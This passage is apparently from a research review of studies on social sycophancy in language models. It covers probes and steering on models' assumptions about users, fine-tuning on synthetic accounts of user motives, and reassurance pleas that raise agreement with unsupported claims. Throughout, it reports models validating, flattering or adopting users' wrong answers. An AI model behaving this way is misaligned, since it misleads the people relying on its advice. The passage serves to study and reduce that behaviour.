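| Is right | Rose for 2 | Rose for 3 |
| Seeks information and guidance | Fell for 7 | Fell for 6 |

Assumptions about what the user wants reliably affected validation, but the assumption that the user is right did not. The probes for that assumption were among the least accurate, which may be why steering with them worked poorly. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, strengthening the assumption that the user seeks objectivity made replies more indirect.

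The size of these effects is harder to judge because Cheng and colleagues report them as rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means only that every increase in α raised the average rating, however slightly. They describe the overall effect on framing as small.

Steering lowered reply quality modestly by Cheng and colleagues' measure. A reward model, which is trained to predict how good people would find a reply, scored the steered replies at most about 10% lower. The drop grew to about 25% when they trained the probes on only one of the datasets. Steering with probes trained directly on sycophancy ratings reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but lowered the reward by more than 50% in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues take this difference as a sign that assumptions are an intermediate cause of sycophancy, but that doesn't follow, because the directions from the direct probes may simply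 have been worse. A reward model can also miss errors that a person would care about, so the 10% figure doesn't fully measure answer quality.

### Are the stated assumptions after-the-fact stories?

When asked about the user, a model might produce a plausible description that doesn't affect its ordinary replies, just as people often explain their behaviour with reasons that had nothing to do with it.

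The model states its assumptions before it writes the reply, so it isn't justifying something it has already said. But the stated assumptions become part of the context and can influence the reply. Asking for them sometimes made replies more sycophantic, so the correlation of 0.62 may overstate how closely assumptions and replies are linked when the model isn't asked to state its assumptions.

The probes avoid this problem by reading activations from the user's prompt. They show that the information behind the stated assumptions is available before the model describes the user, but not that the description is a report of the model's own internal state. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B predicted GPT-4o's scores almost as well as Llama's own (0.82 against 0.85), so much of what they decode may be information about the message that any capable reader would notice. Probes on the smaller Llama predicted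 its own scores worst of all, at 0.72, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of that model's descriptions.

Steering is stronger evidence because it shows that directions learned from the stated assumptions can change the reply. If the same internal state produced both the description and the reply, steering should also change the model's description of the user. The description changed as expected for 17 of the 27 probes on the larger model, but only 15 of the 36 on the smaller one. The stated assumptions are therefore not entirely made up, at least in the larger model, but the experiments don't establish that the state a model describes is the one that normally drives its reply. Cheng and colleagues say that an unidentified cause could produce both the description and the reply.

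*They Infer What You Meant* describes probes whose labels come from the design of the prompts rather than from the model's own account. In each prompt, a user shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. In one set of prompts, the user only implies which they want, for example by mentioning that the object is a birthday present for their mother or is going in their portfolio. Probes on six models identified the user's wish with 87% to 95% accuracy, compared with 65% for a classifier using word counts.

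The model sometimes represented the user's wish for recognition but didn't act on it. In another set of prompts, where the user's wording made that wish clear, Qwen2.5-3B still offered unrequested feedback 35% of the time. Three of the six models had this problem, which is the opposite of flattery. Steering reduced the rate in Qwen2.5-3B to 2%.

### Where the assumptions come from

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learn these assumptions from conversations between people. They showed participants questions that hint at a wish for reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?" Participants said the asker mainly wanted reassurance or comfort in 94% of cases when the question was for another person, but they expected that kind of support in 58% of cases when they imagined asking an AI system. Models gave such questions high scores for validation-seeking.

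However, the two groups answered slightly different questions. One judged what the asker was seeking, while the other said what support they would expect from an AI system. People may want comfort from a machine without expecting to get it. In a related study that Stanford (2026) describes, users preferred affirming advice, even though it left them more convinced that they were right and less empathetic. Models that assume users like validation may therefore be partly correct.

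Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed a model's assumptions about users by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of synthetic documents about people who use AI. The sets covered the same 1,625 scenarios but gave users different motives: helping others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, completing the task, or exploiting others. In one scenario, a researcher asks for a literature review. The helpful researcher wants to make findings accessible to peers and practitioners, while the exploitative one wants to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.

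Kumar and colleagues then gave 300 advice questions to these models and the original model, using the elicitation prompts from Cheng and colleagues. They measured how well a model's assumption that the user seeks validation predicted a validating reply.

| Model | Correlation with a validating reply |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 |
| Trained on users who help others | 0.15 |
| Trained on users who pursue their own goals | 0.34 |
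| Trained on users who complete tasks | 0.35 |
| Trained on users who exploit others | −0.02 |

In four of the five models, the assumption that the user wants validation predicted validation in the reply, though even a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in validation. The main change in the model trained on exploitative users was that this assumption no longer predicted validation. The assumption that the user is right did (r = 0.35), but it had also done so in the original model (r = 0.28), and with 300 questions a difference that small could be chance.

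This may be because the model trained on exploitative users treated such wishes as manipulation. When one user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a discount on a car repair, the original model described the user as feeling unappreciated and wanting balance. The model trained on exploitative users described them as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Words related to manipulation or gaining advantage appeared in 36% of its descriptions, compared with at most 8% for the other models. Its replies were also the least validating, least indirect and least accepting of the user's framing.

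Besides changing the model's assumptions about users, the training made it choose more manipulative and callous options on a personality test, so general hostility could explain why it offered less comfort. A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, also had low validation and framing scores, but Kumar and colleagues report the correlations only for Qwen.

### Inferred wishes and stated answers

When a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", the model may adopt the stated answer and make a factual error. When a model infers that a user wants reassurance, it usually offers comfort, flattery or softened criticism. A frightened person may need comfort, so a lower validation score doesn't always mean a better reply.

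Several results suggest that these two kinds of agreement have partly different causes. The steering vectors from Cheng and colleagues had only weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and agreement, and Shapira and colleagues reduced factual sycophancy without consistently reducing flattery. Tests of the two behaviours can also rank models in opposite orders. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual agreement and the least on ELEPHANT.

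When a user suggests an answer, this also changes what models assume about the user. On trivia questions, the average score for seeking validation was 0.16 when the user gave no opinion and 0.49 when the user suggested a wrong answer. The average score for being right was 0.25 after a wrong suggestion and 0.78 after a correct one, so the models' assumptions often reflected that the user was mistaken. The averages don't show whether this was true in the cases where the models then agreed with the wrong answer.

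Asking for reassurance can also make a model more likely to agree with a claim. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested nine open models on statements containing unsupported assumptions, such as a person's claim to know why a partner is ignoring them. Adding "I really need reassurance that I am right about this" raised agreement by 22 percentage points. On forum posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, a similar plea made models side with the writer 15 points more often. Expressing distress without asking for reassurance added only 5 points on the posts and almost nothing on the statements. Because the plea states the wish openly, the models may have been following a request instead of acting on an inference about the user.
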